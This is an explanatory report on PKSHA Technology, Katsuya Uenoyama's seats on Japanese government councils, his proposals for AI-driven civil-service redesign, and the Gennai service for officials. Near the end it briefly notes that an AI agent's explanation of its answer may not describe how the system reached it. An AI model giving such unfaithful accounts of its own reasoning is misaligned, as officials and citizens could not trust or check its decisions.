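# PKSHA Technology and Katsuya Uenoyama's role in Japanese AI policy

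## The company and its founder, 2012 to 2026

Katsuya Uenoyama is a Japanese entrepreneur and machine-learning researcher who founded PKSHA Technology, a listed Tokyo company, in 2012 and still runs it. PKSHA sells artificial intelligence to other businesses, both as custom systems for jobs such as credit scoring and factory inspection and as ready-made software that answers questions from customers and staff by chat or telephone. Uenoyama's views reach the Cabinet through the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council (the Reform Council), a body of ministers and outside experts that the Cabinet Secretariat runs and on which he is an expert member.

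### From consulting to a university start-up

According to PKSHA Technology's *Profile of Executives*, Uenoyama began his career in the Tokyo and Seoul offices of Boston Consulting Group, an American management consultancy, where he worked mainly on the internet and software industry. He then helped GREE International, the US arm of a Japanese mobile-games company, launch its Silicon Valley office, and analysed large activity logs from web products. After that, he earned a doctorate in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He studied in Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo, where he also became an assistant professor.

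The company started in October 2012 as AppResearch, with ¥1 million of capital and a plan to analyse data with machine learning. PKSHA Technology's *有価証券報告書* (2025), its annual securities report, gives the rest of the chronology. By June 2013 the firm had moved into a University of Tokyo building for joint work with industry. It became PKSHA Technology in August 2014. Its shares began trading in September 2017 on Mothers, the Tokyo Stock Exchange's market for young companies, and have traded on Prime, the exchange's top tier, since September 2024.

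Published profiles of Uenoyama, such as the World Economic Forum's *Katsuya Uenoyama*, do not mention a co-founder. He may have had an early partner in Naofumi Yamada, who held 7.67% of the company's shares in September 2025, more than any other individual except Uenoyama.

Uenoyama held 30.35% of PKSHA's shares, and his asset-management company, LUCE Capital, held another 3.55%. Their combined stake of slightly more than a third is enough under Japanese company law to block a merger or a change to the articles of incorporation. He was the only executive on a board of six when PKSHA filed the report in December 2025. The report lists his possible departure among the risks to the business.

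Matsuo is PKSHA's technical adviser, and in September 2025 he owned 1.25% of the company. At the April 2026 share price of ¥2,882 given in Japan IR's *Q1 FY2026 Financial Summary* (2026), that stake would be worth about ¥1.1 billion.

### What PKSHA sells

Between 2013 and 2015, PKSHA's engineers wrote seven reusable components, which the company calls algorithm modules. Each does one task: predicting the next event in a series, recommending products, spotting anomalies, recognising objects in images, interpreting text, steering a conversation, or learning from a record of past actions. Nearly everything the company has sold since combines such modules.

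The made-to-order business, AI Research & Solution, starts with a client's problem. PKSHA does joint research with the client, adapts and combines modules, and installs the result in the client's software or machines. It looks for partners that lead their industries, because those companies hold the most data for training AI systems. PKSHA then puts the reusable parts into its other business, AI SaaS ("software as a service", or programs that customers rent over the internet). Its products include PKSHA ChatAgent, which answers typed questions; PKSHA VoiceAgent, which handles spoken ones; PKSHA FAQ, which manages standard answers; an AI help desk for a company's own staff; and Yomel, which takes minutes of meetings.

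Both businesses charge an initial set-up fee and then a monthly licence fee. Custom systems take more labour because each one must be developed for a single client, while the same chat product can be supplied to many. In the year to September 2025, AI SaaS brought in about two-fifths of revenue but more than half of the profit of the two segments combined.

When a bank customer who has lost a card types a question into the chat window on the bank's website, PKSHA's software interprets it with the help of a dictionary of Japanese expressions particular to the industry. A text-understanding module sorts the question by type, and a dialogue module selects how the conversation should proceed. The customer then gets an answer, or a member of staff steps in if the bank has automated only part of the work. For telephone calls, the software must first recognise the speech. PKSHA uses data from each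 exchange to make the answers more accurate, and credits this loop for the high share of its clients that keep renewing.

That design predates generative AI, which composes new text or images instead of choosing among prepared ones. PKSHA's researchers have since worked on software that uses a large body of documents to write an answer to each question. PKSHA Technology's *News* lists a major update that gave ChatAgent the features of a conversational AI agent. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task of several steps instead of only answering a question. In the case of the lost card, a full agent would block the card, order a new one and tell the customer when to expect it.

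### Whose models?

PKSHA mainly applies large models that other firms have trained. According to its securities report, the company combines large language models (the systems behind services like ChatGPT) with its own technology and sells the combination. In the year to September 2025, it spent about ¥110 million, or 0.5% of revenue, on research and development. It also made about ¥930 million of capital investments, largely in software development and equipment such as servers. A company that trained frontier models would spend far more.

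With PKSHA Voice KIT, a product from August 2026, for example, customers pay for help choosing and fitting voice AI engines. Cloud Watch's *PKSHA、複数の音声AIエンジンを活用できるプラットフォーム「PKSHA Voice KIT」を提供* (2026) describes it as a platform that gathers a variety of these engines and helps customers choose and use them.

This position lets PKSHA adopt a better engine whenever somebody builds one. It also leaves the company exposed if anyone, including the makers of the big models, starts to sell a general-purpose product that does the same job without the fitting. In its securities report, PKSHA acknowledges that it could lose new orders and existing customers because of rapid technical change or general-purpose rivals. Nothing in the accounts up to mid-2026 suggests that this has happened yet.

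### Revenue, profit and staff

The group's revenue has grown quickly, especially recently. The figures for the nine months to June 2026 come from PKSHA Technology's third-quarter results, *2026年９月期 第３四半期決算短信〔ＩＦＲＳ〕（連結）* (2026). "Business profit" is revenue minus the cost of sales and overheads.

| | Year to Sept 2024 | Year to Sept 2025 | Nine months to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥16.9 billion | ¥21.8 billion | ¥28.3 billion |
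| Business profit | about ¥3.1 billion | ¥3.9 billion | ¥4.7 billion |
| Profit for shareholders | ¥2.1 billion | ¥2.7 billion | ¥2.6 billion |
| Employees at period end | 683 | 1,001 | – |

Revenue for nine months of the latest year was 84% higher than in the same months of 2024–25 and exceeded the total for that whole year. Business profit rose by 46%. Profit for shareholders fell by 2%, though the earlier period had included a one-off gain from selling part of PKSHA's stake in Sapeet, a former subsidiary.

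Much of PKSHA's growth comes from acquisitions. In August 2025 it acquired Circulation, which places experienced freelance professionals with businesses that need to solve a management problem. That month it also borrowed ¥7 billion from Mizuho Bank, with Circulation's shares as security. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 62% of X Capital, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Shares of X Capital Inc.* (2026).

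The effect is visible in the half-year to March 2026, when revenue rose to ¥18.7 billion from ¥10.1 billion a year earlier, according to PKSHA Technology's half-year report, *半期報告書* (2026). The made-to-order AI business supplied only about ¥1.6 billion of the ¥8.6 billion increase, going by the segment figures in Envalith's *PKSHA Technology Inc*. It still grew by a healthy 31%, but total revenue grew by 84%. Japan IR reported that a newer segment called "AI Powered Worker" grew about sevenfold in the first quarter, to ¥3.2 billion. That segment probably includes Circulation.

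The term "AI company" described PKSHA only loosely even before these purchases. It has owned Itec, a maker of car-park equipment, since 2019. Itec's sales of ¥5.8 billion in the year to September 2025 equalled about a quarter of group revenue. PKSHA says the machines let it collect data from physical places and develop services on top, and its research that year included testing a number-plate recognition camera.

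The company also publishes a customer count, which has risen steadily. International House of Japan's *Katsuya Uenoyama* gives about 2,600 companies, GRIC's *Katsuya Uenoyama*, for a 2025 conference, gives about 4,400, and Toyo Keizai Online's *上野山 勝也*, from November 2026, gives more than 4,800. These three biographies use nearly the same wording, so the number probably comes from PKSHA. It is a running total since the founding and would include customers that have since left.

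### People and software evolving together

PKSHA's stated vision is the "co-evolution" of people and software, in which software improves as people use it and people can do more as they are freed from routine work. The company ties this to Japan's shortage of workers, which it hopes to relieve by making each worker more productive.

Writing for a wider public, Uenoyama (2026) argued in *日本で｢仕事を奪うAI｣は定着しなかった* ("AI that takes jobs did not take root in Japan") that Japanese workplaces have instead adopted what he calls connective AI, which sits between people and smooths their work and communication. His evidence comes from PKSHA's own customers, including the railway company JR East and Nomura Real Estate Holdings. Two weeks later, Uenoyama (2026), in *｢米中AI｣に規模では勝てない日本の《職人技》という活路*, divided AI into a game of scale, which Japan cannot win against the United States and China, and a game of craftsmanship,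 which PKSHA plays and in which he thinks Japan has a chance to produce another Walkman.

The claim about jobs deserves some caution because PKSHA's customers are a selected group, and the securities report presents its customer-service products as automating work that people used to do by hand, in call centres and elsewhere. If an employer could not fill those posts anyway, nobody has lost a job, but if it could, somebody may have. Finding out which is more common would require employment data, not just PKSHA's client list.

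### The Japan AI Index

In June 2026 PKSHA joined Matsuo's laboratory (now the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory) and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, in a project to collect data. They plan a "Japan AI Index" (a provisional name) to track how generative AI affects work, industry, the economy and education in Japan. The announcement, PKSHA Technology's *Matsuo Lab (UTokyo), PKSHA, and Anthropic Partner* (2026), describes two streams of data.

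The first stream is statistics on the use of language models. Anthropic already publishes an Economic Index, which sorts anonymised Claude use by occupation and task, and will supply the aggregated figures behind it. The second is Japanese data on employment, education and productivity by industry, along with occupational data such as Japan O*NET, a public database of what each job involves. Researchers can presumably link the two streams by occupation. If people use Claude heavily for the tasks of one occupation, researchers can check how many people work in it and whether their numbers, pay or output then change.

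The partners want to measure how far AI has spread in each industry, which tasks are passing from people to AI, how adoption relates to GDP, employment and wages, where productivity is changing, and which skills workers will need. Matsuo's laboratory designs the analysis. PKSHA contributes its experience deploying AI in companies and is responsible for making the index a standard.

The announcement included two early results from February 2026 Claude data. Claude use relative to the working-age population is concentrated in urban areas such as Tokyo, Osaka and Kanagawa. In computing and mathematical occupations, where adoption is highest, Japanese use is 40% of the American level.

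Both numbers cover only Claude, so an office where everyone uses a rival's chatbot would look like an office without AI. The plan allows for other sources of usage data but names only Anthropic's. Linking adoption to wages will be even harder, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in ways that affect pay regardless of AI.

The announcement presents the laboratory as the source of academic neutrality, but the laboratory's head advises PKSHA and owns shares in it, and the other two partners sell AI. These interests do not necessarily bias the results, but publishing the methods and as much of the data as privacy allows would let outsiders check.

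In his comment on the launch, Uenoyama described a debate about AI that swings between "we simply must adopt it" and the fear of losing jobs, and he presented the index as a way out of it. He wants Japan to establish the facts, work out their implications, and only then discuss what kind of AI society would suit the country, without copying the leading AI nations. The partners scheduled the first report and an interactive dashboard for around the autumn of fiscal 2026, with quarterly updates and annual reports to follow. Neither the report nor the dashboard appears to have come out by early December.

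## Seats on government bodies, up to 2025

Uenoyama has advised the Japanese government through at least five posts. PKSHA Technology's profile lists him, without dates, as a member of an economy ministry committee on putting AI principles into practice and of a working group of the Digital Market Competition Council. By November 2024 he was also an adviser to the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, according to his own remarks to ministers in Cabinet Secretariat minutes. He also sits on the agency's Digital Society Concept Council and has been an expert member of the Reform Council since it began in October 2023. Most of his recorded remarks to ministers come from Reform Council meetings.

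### The economy ministry's committee and Japan's AI rules

In 2019 the government adopted seven broad principles for AI, covering matters such as privacy, security and fairness. These were too general to show companies what to do in practice, and the economy ministry's committee had the job of working that out. In July 2021 the committee concluded that Japan did not, for the time being, need binding rules for AI systems in general, and that outside a few specific areas the government should rely on voluntary guidance. It published governance guidelines the same month. A company that follows them analyses the risks of its AI system, sets goals, builds and runs a management process to meet those goals, evaluates the results, and reassesses the risks as circumstances change.

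These were the committee's joint conclusions. Uenoyama may have agreed with all of them, but the report is poor evidence of what he argued himself.

In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries merged the guidelines with two older sets into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary and give separate advice to AI developers, providers and business users. PKSHA would mostly count as a provider, since it builds other firms' models into services.

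The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 kept to this approach. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole Cabinet under the prime minister, and required the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy. If someone's use of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance, but the law does not provide for fines. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its four aims are to use AI more, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, make it trustworthy, and adapt work and society to it.

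Uenoyama had no seat on the expert bodies closest to that plan. The AI Strategy Council, which advised on AI policy before the law, had eight members, including its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, according to the Cabinet Office's member list for its tenth meeting. The expert panel that succeeded it started with sixteen members, and its first member list includes all eight from the council, with Matsuo again as chair. The new members included Ren Ito, co-founder and chief operating officer of the Tokyo AI developer Sakana AI, and Yosuke Okada, chief executive of ABEJA, which sells AI systems to businesses much as PKSHA does. The government was therefore willing to appoint executives of AI companies. Officials may not have wanted a second person from PKSHA because Matsuo was already its technical adviser, but that is a guess.

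### Competition policy and the Digital Agency

The government set up the Digital Market Competition Council in 2019 to examine the power of large online platforms. The council studied smartphones, where Apple and Google control both the operating systems and the main app stores. That study led to a 2024 law that requires the two companies to allow rival stores and payment systems. The law took full effect on 18 December 2025, according to the Digital Agency's *第11回デジタル社会構想会議 議事録* (2025). Uenoyama has described his part only as work on competition policy, so it is unclear whether he contributed to the smartphone study.

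The Digital Society Concept Council discusses the Priority Plan, the government's regularly updated programme of digital policy. Eight members attended its online meeting on 4 December 2025, and five were absent. The Digital Agency listed the absentees by surname only, but the Uenoyama among them is almost certainly Katsuya Uenoyama, because the surname is rare. Three of the absentees sent written opinions, but he did not.

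Murakami, a member who did attend, had run digital reform in business and argued from that experience that adding technology to separate parts of a process makes it 5% or 10% more efficient, while gains of 30% or 40% require redesigning the whole process. Uenoyama made a very similar argument to the Reform Council three weeks later, in his December 2025 paper.

### How the Reform Council works

The Reform Council's task is to keep public services going as the workforce shrinks. The government expects the population aged 15 to 64 to fall by a quarter between 2022 and 2050, to about 55 million. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, chaired the council when it began. The other members were ministers and six outside experts: Uenoyama; Takahiro Sato, the mayor of Yamagata; the law professor Joji Shishido; the economist Makiko Nakamuro; Toshio Taki of Money Forward, which makes accounting software;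 and Soichiro Minami of Visional, a recruitment company. By November 2024, Taki and Minami had left, and Toshiaki Higashihara of Hitachi, the lawyer Takane Hori and Tsugumasa Muraoka, the governor of Yamaguchi, had joined.

The prime minister has since stepped back. Sanae Takaichi attended in December 2025, but Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital administrative and fiscal reform, chaired the meeting, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第12回） 議事録等* (2025). In 2026 Matsumoto shared the chair with the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara. Takaichi is not on the attendance lists for the April and July meetings, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第13回） 議事録等* (2026) and *デジタル行財政改革会議（第14回） 議事録等* (2026), so the expert members lost direct access to the one person who could give instructions to every minister in the room.

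At a typical meeting, the minister in charge presents slides, other ministers report progress, and the experts speak in turn. Reporters then come in for the closing remarks. Kishida and his successor, Shigeru Ishiba, used these remarks to assign tasks to named ministers. The council decides quickly. In December 2023 the minister in charge, Taro Kono, asked whether it would adopt its interim report, and members answered "yes". Expert members can influence such a report, but are unlikely to do so once it is up for adoption at the end of a meeting.

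Meetings have also become shorter. The December 2025 and April 2026 sessions each took 30 minutes. Six experts attended in December, so an equal split would have given each at most five minutes. They can say much more in their written papers, which the Cabinet Secretariat publishes on its website along with minutes of who said what. An absent member can send a statement for the minutes, as Muraoka did for April 2025. A separate Advisory Board of nine business and local-government leaders, which does not include Uenoyama, meets in private and publishes its papers and a summary.

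The table covers ten of the fourteen meetings up to July 2026.

| Meeting | Date | Minutes long | Uenoyama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 October 2023 | 60 | Present |
| 3rd | 20 December 2023 | 45 | Present |
| 4th | 22 February 2024 | 45 | Present |
| 8th | 12 November 2024 | 40 | Present |
| 9th | 20 February 2025 | 40 | Absent |
| 10th | 22 April 2025 | 55 | Absent |
| 11th | 13 June 2025 | 25 | Absent |
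| 12th | 24 December 2025 | 30 | Present |
| 13th | 20 April 2026 | 30 | Present |
| 14th | 7 July 2026 | 30 | Present |

In November 2024, when the minister announced work on a basic policy on the use of data, Uenoyama attended the council and called for Japan to design its data laws strategically. He then missed three meetings in a row, the last in June 2025. For the April meeting, the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第10回） 議事録等* (2025) contains a statement from Muraoka but none from him. The agenda in the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第11回） 議事録等* (2025) shows that the June meeting took up the council's second annual report and the data policy, its two main products of that year. Uenoyama may have given officials his views in private, but otherwise he can have had little to do with either document after November 2024.

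The council's main product in its first year was a June 2024 policy under which central and local government build shared computer systems. A year later, officials had settled plans for eleven such systems, including ones for handling building permits and vetting companies that want to bid for public contracts. In July 2026, the government decided to turn the council into the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, a change Uenoyama welcomed in his paper for that month's meeting.

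### What he told ministers in 2023 and 2024

Uenoyama was the first expert to speak at the first meeting. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *デジタル行財政改革会議（第1回） 議事録等* (2023), he said that AI and digital tools could get Japan more than halfway to maintaining and improving public services with fewer people. He proposed doing this through "co-evolution", an idea PKSHA also promotes. He argued that as the population falls, each citizen has fewer people nearby who can help, so the government should use software to make citizens more capable and connect them to experts far away.

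Uenoyama's example was the rule that a qualified person must inspect equipment such as fire alarms on site. Under his design, someone still goes to the building, carrying a device that uploads photographs for a remote specialist to check. Data collected from each inspection also helps later inspectors. He said an earlier reform body had made good progress on this rule once people saw that nobody would lose their job.

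He then named two changes that companies could not make themselves, which were to reconsider which jobs belong to municipalities, prefectures and the national government, and to stop demanding perfection. AI will never be 100% accurate, he argued, and self-driving cars will cause accidents, though far fewer than human drivers do. He said the government should therefore decide in advance who is liable, with insurance covering part of the cost, and provide places such as special zones where the systems can improve through use. He also warned ministers against treating a small online outcry as public opinion, and suggested using data to check how many people object.

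By December 2025 the government had worked out a general direction for clarifying who pays when a self-driving vehicle causes harm, and was considering a law on accident investigation. But the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had told the same first meeting that his ministry meant to review liability, so Uenoyama was probably raising an issue it was already willing to address.

On shared systems, too, Uenoyama gave reasons for a policy the government already favoured. In February 2024 he argued against having some 1,800 local governments each build their own software, because software can be copied at almost no cost and skilled engineers are too scarce to spread across all of them. He wanted central government to write the programs and local governments to find out what residents need. His written paper compares the change to giving up a tug-of-war for a ball-toss game, in which everyone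 throws what they have into the same basket. Kishida ended the meeting by telling ministers to prepare common systems, but Kono had already presented that plan before Uenoyama spoke, along with the figure that 950 local governments had three or fewer staff working on digital matters.

In November 2024, Uenoyama described the AI industry as the five fingers of a hand. The little finger is citizens, and the ring finger is the applications, robots and legal guidelines through which people encounter AI. The middle finger is AI models, the index finger is semiconductors, and the thumb is energy. Because different ministries are responsible for different fingers, he wanted one plan covering all five, including which parts Japanese companies should hold and where to cooperate with other countries.

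He thought the ring finger was the key. If companies from countries without close ties to Japan took over every point of contact with citizens, including public services, he believed Japan would lose control of its own society. He also warned that Japan might organize its medical data only for one AI system to learn from all of it and for the profits to go elsewhere.

### A seller of AI as an adviser

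PKSHA sells AI applications, and Uenoyama told ministers that private companies could build these. In December 2023 he had also advised the government to standardise its back-office systems but keep those that deal with citizens flexible, because he said AI would take over customer contact within three to five years. Both pieces of advice make sense on their merits, but they also favour the market in which his company operates.

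The overlap goes back to the first meeting, where Kono proposed moving residents' telephone enquiries from town halls to AI, chatbots or a common call centre. PKSHA sells software for all three. But a single national chatbot could replace hundreds of separate purchases by local governments, which would hurt PKSHA unless it won the national contract.

Other members also have commercial interests. Minami, the recruitment executive, urged public bodies to hire more digital specialists from the private sector, and told the first meeting that his company already helped them recruit. In a written statement for February 2024, he offered the company's full cooperation with trials of public-sector recruiters. The question of commercial interest is sharper for Matsuo, who chairs the panel on national AI strategy while owning shares in PKSHA.

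In November 2024 Uenoyama introduced his remarks with a fair description of his position, saying that he spoke as the head of an AI company, as an engineer and as someone with public posts. However, in his remarks at the four meetings in the table that he had attended up to that date, he did not say whether PKSHA had government contracts or hoped to win any. The company benefits from the seat at least through publicity. It issued a press release about his next appearance, titled *Representative Director UENOYAMA Katsuya Presents Proposals for AI-Driven Administrative Reforms*.

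There is still a good case for having people like him on the council. Someone who has installed AI in call centres and factories knows how often it fails and what staff do when it does, and officials who have only read about it may not. Taki made a similar contribution in February 2024 when he explained that a ministry has to list its existing tasks and remove the unnecessary ones before it can specify a new system. The council also includes a mayor and a governor, whose administrations have to pay for such systems and use them, and anyone can read what the experts submit. But none of this justifies leaving out his company's government business, which he could list in a line or two at the top of each paper.

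## Proposals for redesigning government work, December 2025 to April 2026

Uenoyama returned to the Reform Council on 24 December 2025 with a paper arguing that AI will do little for a shrinking civil service unless ministries change how they work. He followed it in April 2026 with a second paper on why office work takes its current form and what should replace it.

### Why adding AI is not enough

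Ministries are finding it increasingly hard to hire young officials. In December, Uenoyama argued that giving the remaining junior staff AI tools for routine work would bring only temporary relief. AI would speed up individual tasks, but the meetings and approvals around them would remain, so the savings would be limited while the staff shortage kept growing. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's December minutes, he told ministers that such an arrangement would very probably break down at some point.

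He concludes that as ministries introduce the tools, they should reconsider the order of work, who makes each judgement and who does which job. He calls this DX (digital transformation), as opposed to merely computerising existing work.

Whether redesigning the work saves more time than using AI for drafting depends on how officials spend their hours, and Uenoyama gives no figures for that. For example, if a policy document takes two hours of staff time to draft and eight for meetings, corrections and approvals, halving the drafting time with AI would save one hour, while halving the rest through a redesign would save four. If those hours were reversed, the drafting tool would save more time.

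### Five levels of reform

Uenoyama ranks reforms on a five-level scale but does not follow any one task through all five levels. The last column of the table does this as an illustration, using a service he mentions elsewhere in the paper, telling parents about childcare support.

| Level | What changes | His examples | Illustration: childcare support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software takes over existing tasks | Help with drafting; automatic handling of routine jobs | AI drafts a leaflet, and the office approves and posts it as before |
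| 2 | Part of an existing workflow | AI does some of the sorting and judging | AI picks out families that probably qualify, and an official checks the list |
| 3 | The work of a whole department | Fewer layers of approval and message-passing; new ways of evaluating staff | One official approves the rules and wording once, and notices then go out without further sign-off |
| 4 | The roles of people and AI in making and carrying out policy | "AI First" operations; broad listening | AI notifies each family when it becomes eligible and analyses the replies, and officials decide whether to change the scheme |
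| 5 | How ministries work together | New organisational structures and budgeting | Registering a birth sets off every benefit the family is due, whichever ministry pays |

He puts the threshold at Level 3 because a department at that level starts to remove steps instead of speeding them up. He also places personnel reform at Level 3, presumably because officials will keep circulating papers for approval as long as their evaluations reward it.

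Broad listening, his example for Level 4, means using AI to collect and analyse the views of large numbers of citizens. Uenoyama pairs it with evidence-based policymaking (EBPM). A ministry can use broad listening to learn that parents want longer nursery hours, but it needs EBPM to find out whether longer hours help parents stay in work, by comparing places that have them with places that do not. Makiko Nakamuro, the economist on the council, similarly said at the same meeting that collecting data does not by itself lead to wise spending. Broad listening also covers only people who choose to give their views.

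The levels need not be reached strictly in order. A ministry could reach Level 4 without Level 3 by using AI to sort thousands of public comments and then sending the summary up the same chain of approvals as before. Uenoyama's own April paper lists an extension of broad listening among the quick, early measures.

### The multi-layered telephone game

Uenoyama's April paper, *公務員の働く環境DXに関する提言* (2026) ("Proposals on DX of the working environment for civil servants"), traces these approvals to the way organisations designed their work when only people could handle language. If a minister needed to know what a local office had learned, one person had to write it down, another had to summarise it and a third had to explain it in a meeting. Generative AI can now handle language too, so Uenoyama thinks all work built on the old assumption is open to redesign.

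He calls the present system a multi-layered telephone game, after the children's game in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it down a line. Ministries and departments pass information sideways when they consult each other, and officials pass it up and down when they seek approval. Each of these chains feeds into others. He says this slows decisions, degrades information and duplicates work.

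He also grants that the game has three benefits, which a ministry would lose if it simply cut the chain. Juniors learn to make policy and reconcile competing interests by taking part in decisions stage by stage. Colleagues pass on tacit knowledge that experienced people have never written down. Repeated review protects the quality of policy and controls risks.

Uenoyama proposes training juniors by using AI to record how decisions were reached, so that they can study difficult judgements directly. He also wants simulated policymaking, so that they can practise without waiting for a real case. He proposes making tacit knowledge explicit and sharing it. He says that quality control needs redesigning too, but he proposes no specific replacement. This is the biggest gap in the paper, because checking is the main reason for having layers of approval.

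The training proposals respond to his warning in December that AI could end the career path on which officials become senior by accumulating experience. He wanted government to plan personnel rules, training and job rotation together with any labour saving. Records of past decisions would help officials learn, much as old games help chess players, but officials also have to learn from their own failures. The simulations would have to be good enough to give them that experience.

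The plan has two stages. In the first one to two years, ministries would seek quick gains from software that turns meetings into task lists, drafts and summarises documents, and finds existing knowledge. Over three to ten years, they would rebuild their work around AI, with agents coordinating between ministries and a new system of training. He wants some of these agents to catch problems that fall between two ministries, and compares such problems to a fly ball in baseball that drops because each fielder leaves it to another.

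Most of the quick wins are at Level 1 or 2, the kind of reform he had called insufficient four months earlier. He includes them because visible results help new methods spread through an organisation. But they could also hinder that spread if faster paperwork makes the old chain bearable enough to keep.

### Software written by AI

Uenoyama argues that requirements also get distorted as they pass from person to person in government software development. Officials write down what they need, designers turn that into a specification, programmers build it and testers check it. AI can now produce a program from a description in ordinary language, so an official could try a first version early and correct it in small, fast rounds.

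He connects this with Conway's law, the observation that organisations build systems that mirror their lines of communication. Departments that rarely talk to each other, for example, tend to order systems that do not connect. He therefore wants government to redesign its organisation and its software at the same time.

The case for faster development is strong, but somebody also has to maintain the program. Japanese officials change posts regularly, so a successor could inherit a tool that nobody in the office understands.

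At the April meeting, he spoke only about redesign and AI coding. He told ministers that security still limits AI coding, that the technology would advance a great deal within a few years, and that the speed of many digital reforms could depend on whether government masters it. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes also record him describing the telephone game, but not its three useful functions. The written paper, which ministers could read on tablets at their seats, covered those. He had spoken about training in December, but in April he argued aloud for redesigning the chain without giving his reasons for caution.

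### Gennai, the government's own AI service

The government was already giving its staff AI tools when Uenoyama wrote his paper. The Digital Agency began testing Gennai, its generative AI service for officials, inside the agency in May 2025. On 19 December, five days before the paper, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered ministries to make full use of Gennai and to open it to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026. According to Digital Agency slides from that month, about 100,000 had access by 29 May, with another 80,000 to follow. A supplementary budget provided ¥4.4 billion for the programme.

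Gennai started as a collection of applications, most of which agency staff built. Officials can use it to search past answers to parliament, research laws, transcribe recordings or convert badly laid-out spreadsheets into usable tables. Nearly all of this is Level 1 on Uenoyama's scale. A tool that sorts public comments comes closer to Level 2 and is the nearest thing in Gennai to broad listening.

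On 20 October 2026 the agency began to introduce a chat service in which officials can build and run their own AI agents, as 春夏冬 reported in *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始 安全ルール「源内基準」を公表* (2026). A personal workshop for developing software was due by about December.

According to Digital Agency slides from September 2026, the agents follow "skills" written by officials. A skill sets out the steps of a job, the criteria for judging cases, the documents to consult and the exceptions, and an agent can follow it through dozens or hundreds of steps. Officials will be able to share skills across ministries, so someone who has spent ten years checking subsidy applications could leave their method to a successor.

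This is close to Uenoyama's proposal for tacit knowledge. The workshop is close to his proposal for software, since officials can build working prototypes there by describing them. But a successor who only runs the skill may never learn why it works, and so cannot tell when it stops working.

The Digital Agency planned a first workshop for 17 November, where 34 officials from 27 organisations would build prototype AI agents with help from about 20 advisers from AI companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作 デジタル庁が初のワークショップ、27組織34人参加* (2026).

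Another test involves ministers' answers in parliament, which must be accurate, consistent with earlier ones and ready at short notice. On 29 October the agency released a prototype that helps officials find material, draft answers and check them. AiSeek's *デジタル庁、約18万人向けに国会答弁作成支援AIの試作版を提供* (2026) reports that 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries are evaluating it, with full service planned for the session that starts in January 2027. It could relieve a heavy burden, but Uenoyama would count it as Level 1 or 2 if every draft still has to go through the same people.

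Official policy has also moved towards redesign. In April 2026 the internal affairs minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said his ministry would revise workflows as well as build prototypes on Gennai. In June the Digital Agency told ministries in *各府省庁AX/DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2026) that they must reform their work to use shared services such as Gennai effectively. The second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July, calls for a fundamental review of how government decides and works. These policies resemble Uenoyama's argument, but the idea is common in business, and the resemblance does not show that he was the source.

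### Does redesign save more?

Uenoyama says his five levels draw on knowledge from private-sector reform, but the paper names no company and gives no figures for savings. PKSHA has had thousands of customers, so he is well placed to compare those that only installed a tool with those that also removed approvals. Without a published comparison, the claim that Level 3 saves much more rests on his experience.

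The first survey of Gennai users supports the other half of his argument, that tools alone save only a little time. The agency received 6,439 replies in August and September 2026. Among those who used Gennai at least weekly, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計*, 2026). That is nearly 5% of a standard 38¾-hour working week.

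The figure is based on officials' own estimates of their time, and the respondents make up under 4% of the 180,000 staff in the trial. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026) adds that 31.2% of respondents hardly or never used Gennai. Some users spent the time they saved on deeper work, which is useful but does not reduce the number of people a ministry needs. Others feared that work would shift from colleagues who could not use AI to those who could.

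British results are similar. The 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that the time saved had raised productivity. Trials of GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions, used different measures. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within its scope.

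None of these studies measured what happens when an office also removes stages of approval. A ministry could test this by giving Gennai to two similar departments, shortening the approval chain in only one, and comparing hours worked, time to a decision and mistakes. Comparing mistakes matters most, because an office can always save time by checking less.

### Who answers for a decision?

If a ministry wrongly refuses someone a benefit after an AI agent has assessed the application and a single official has approved the result, the applicant needs a reason and somebody to hold responsible. Government guidelines from June 2026 warn that generative AI could make the grounds for official decisions unclear or impossible to trace, leaving the government unable to explain itself to the public.

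Fewer approvals can make responsibility clearer, because when eight people have signed a document, each can assume another read it properly. But the official who remains needs the time and knowledge to disagree with the agent. Uenoyama's decision records would help if they showed what information the agent used and who accepted its advice. The agent's own explanation of its answer is weaker evidence, since it may not describe how the system reached that answer.

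Agents that work across ministries could also spread an error everywhere before anyone notices it. One might read the minutes of a meeting, mistake a proposal for a decision and pass it to four other ministries, whose own agents then start drafting documents on that basis. People who pass a message along can distort it too, but each of them has a chance to notice the error. Permissions are another problem, because each ministry sets its own rules on what information staff may enter into Gennai.

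Ministries had reported no risk incidents with generative AI up to the end of December 2025, according to a Digital Agency summary from March 2026. That record is reassuring about the earlier tools, but it predates the launch of Gennai's agents. In its principles for Gennai, the agency calls for a "human in the loop", with officials taking an appropriate part in the work instead of accepting whatever the AI produces.

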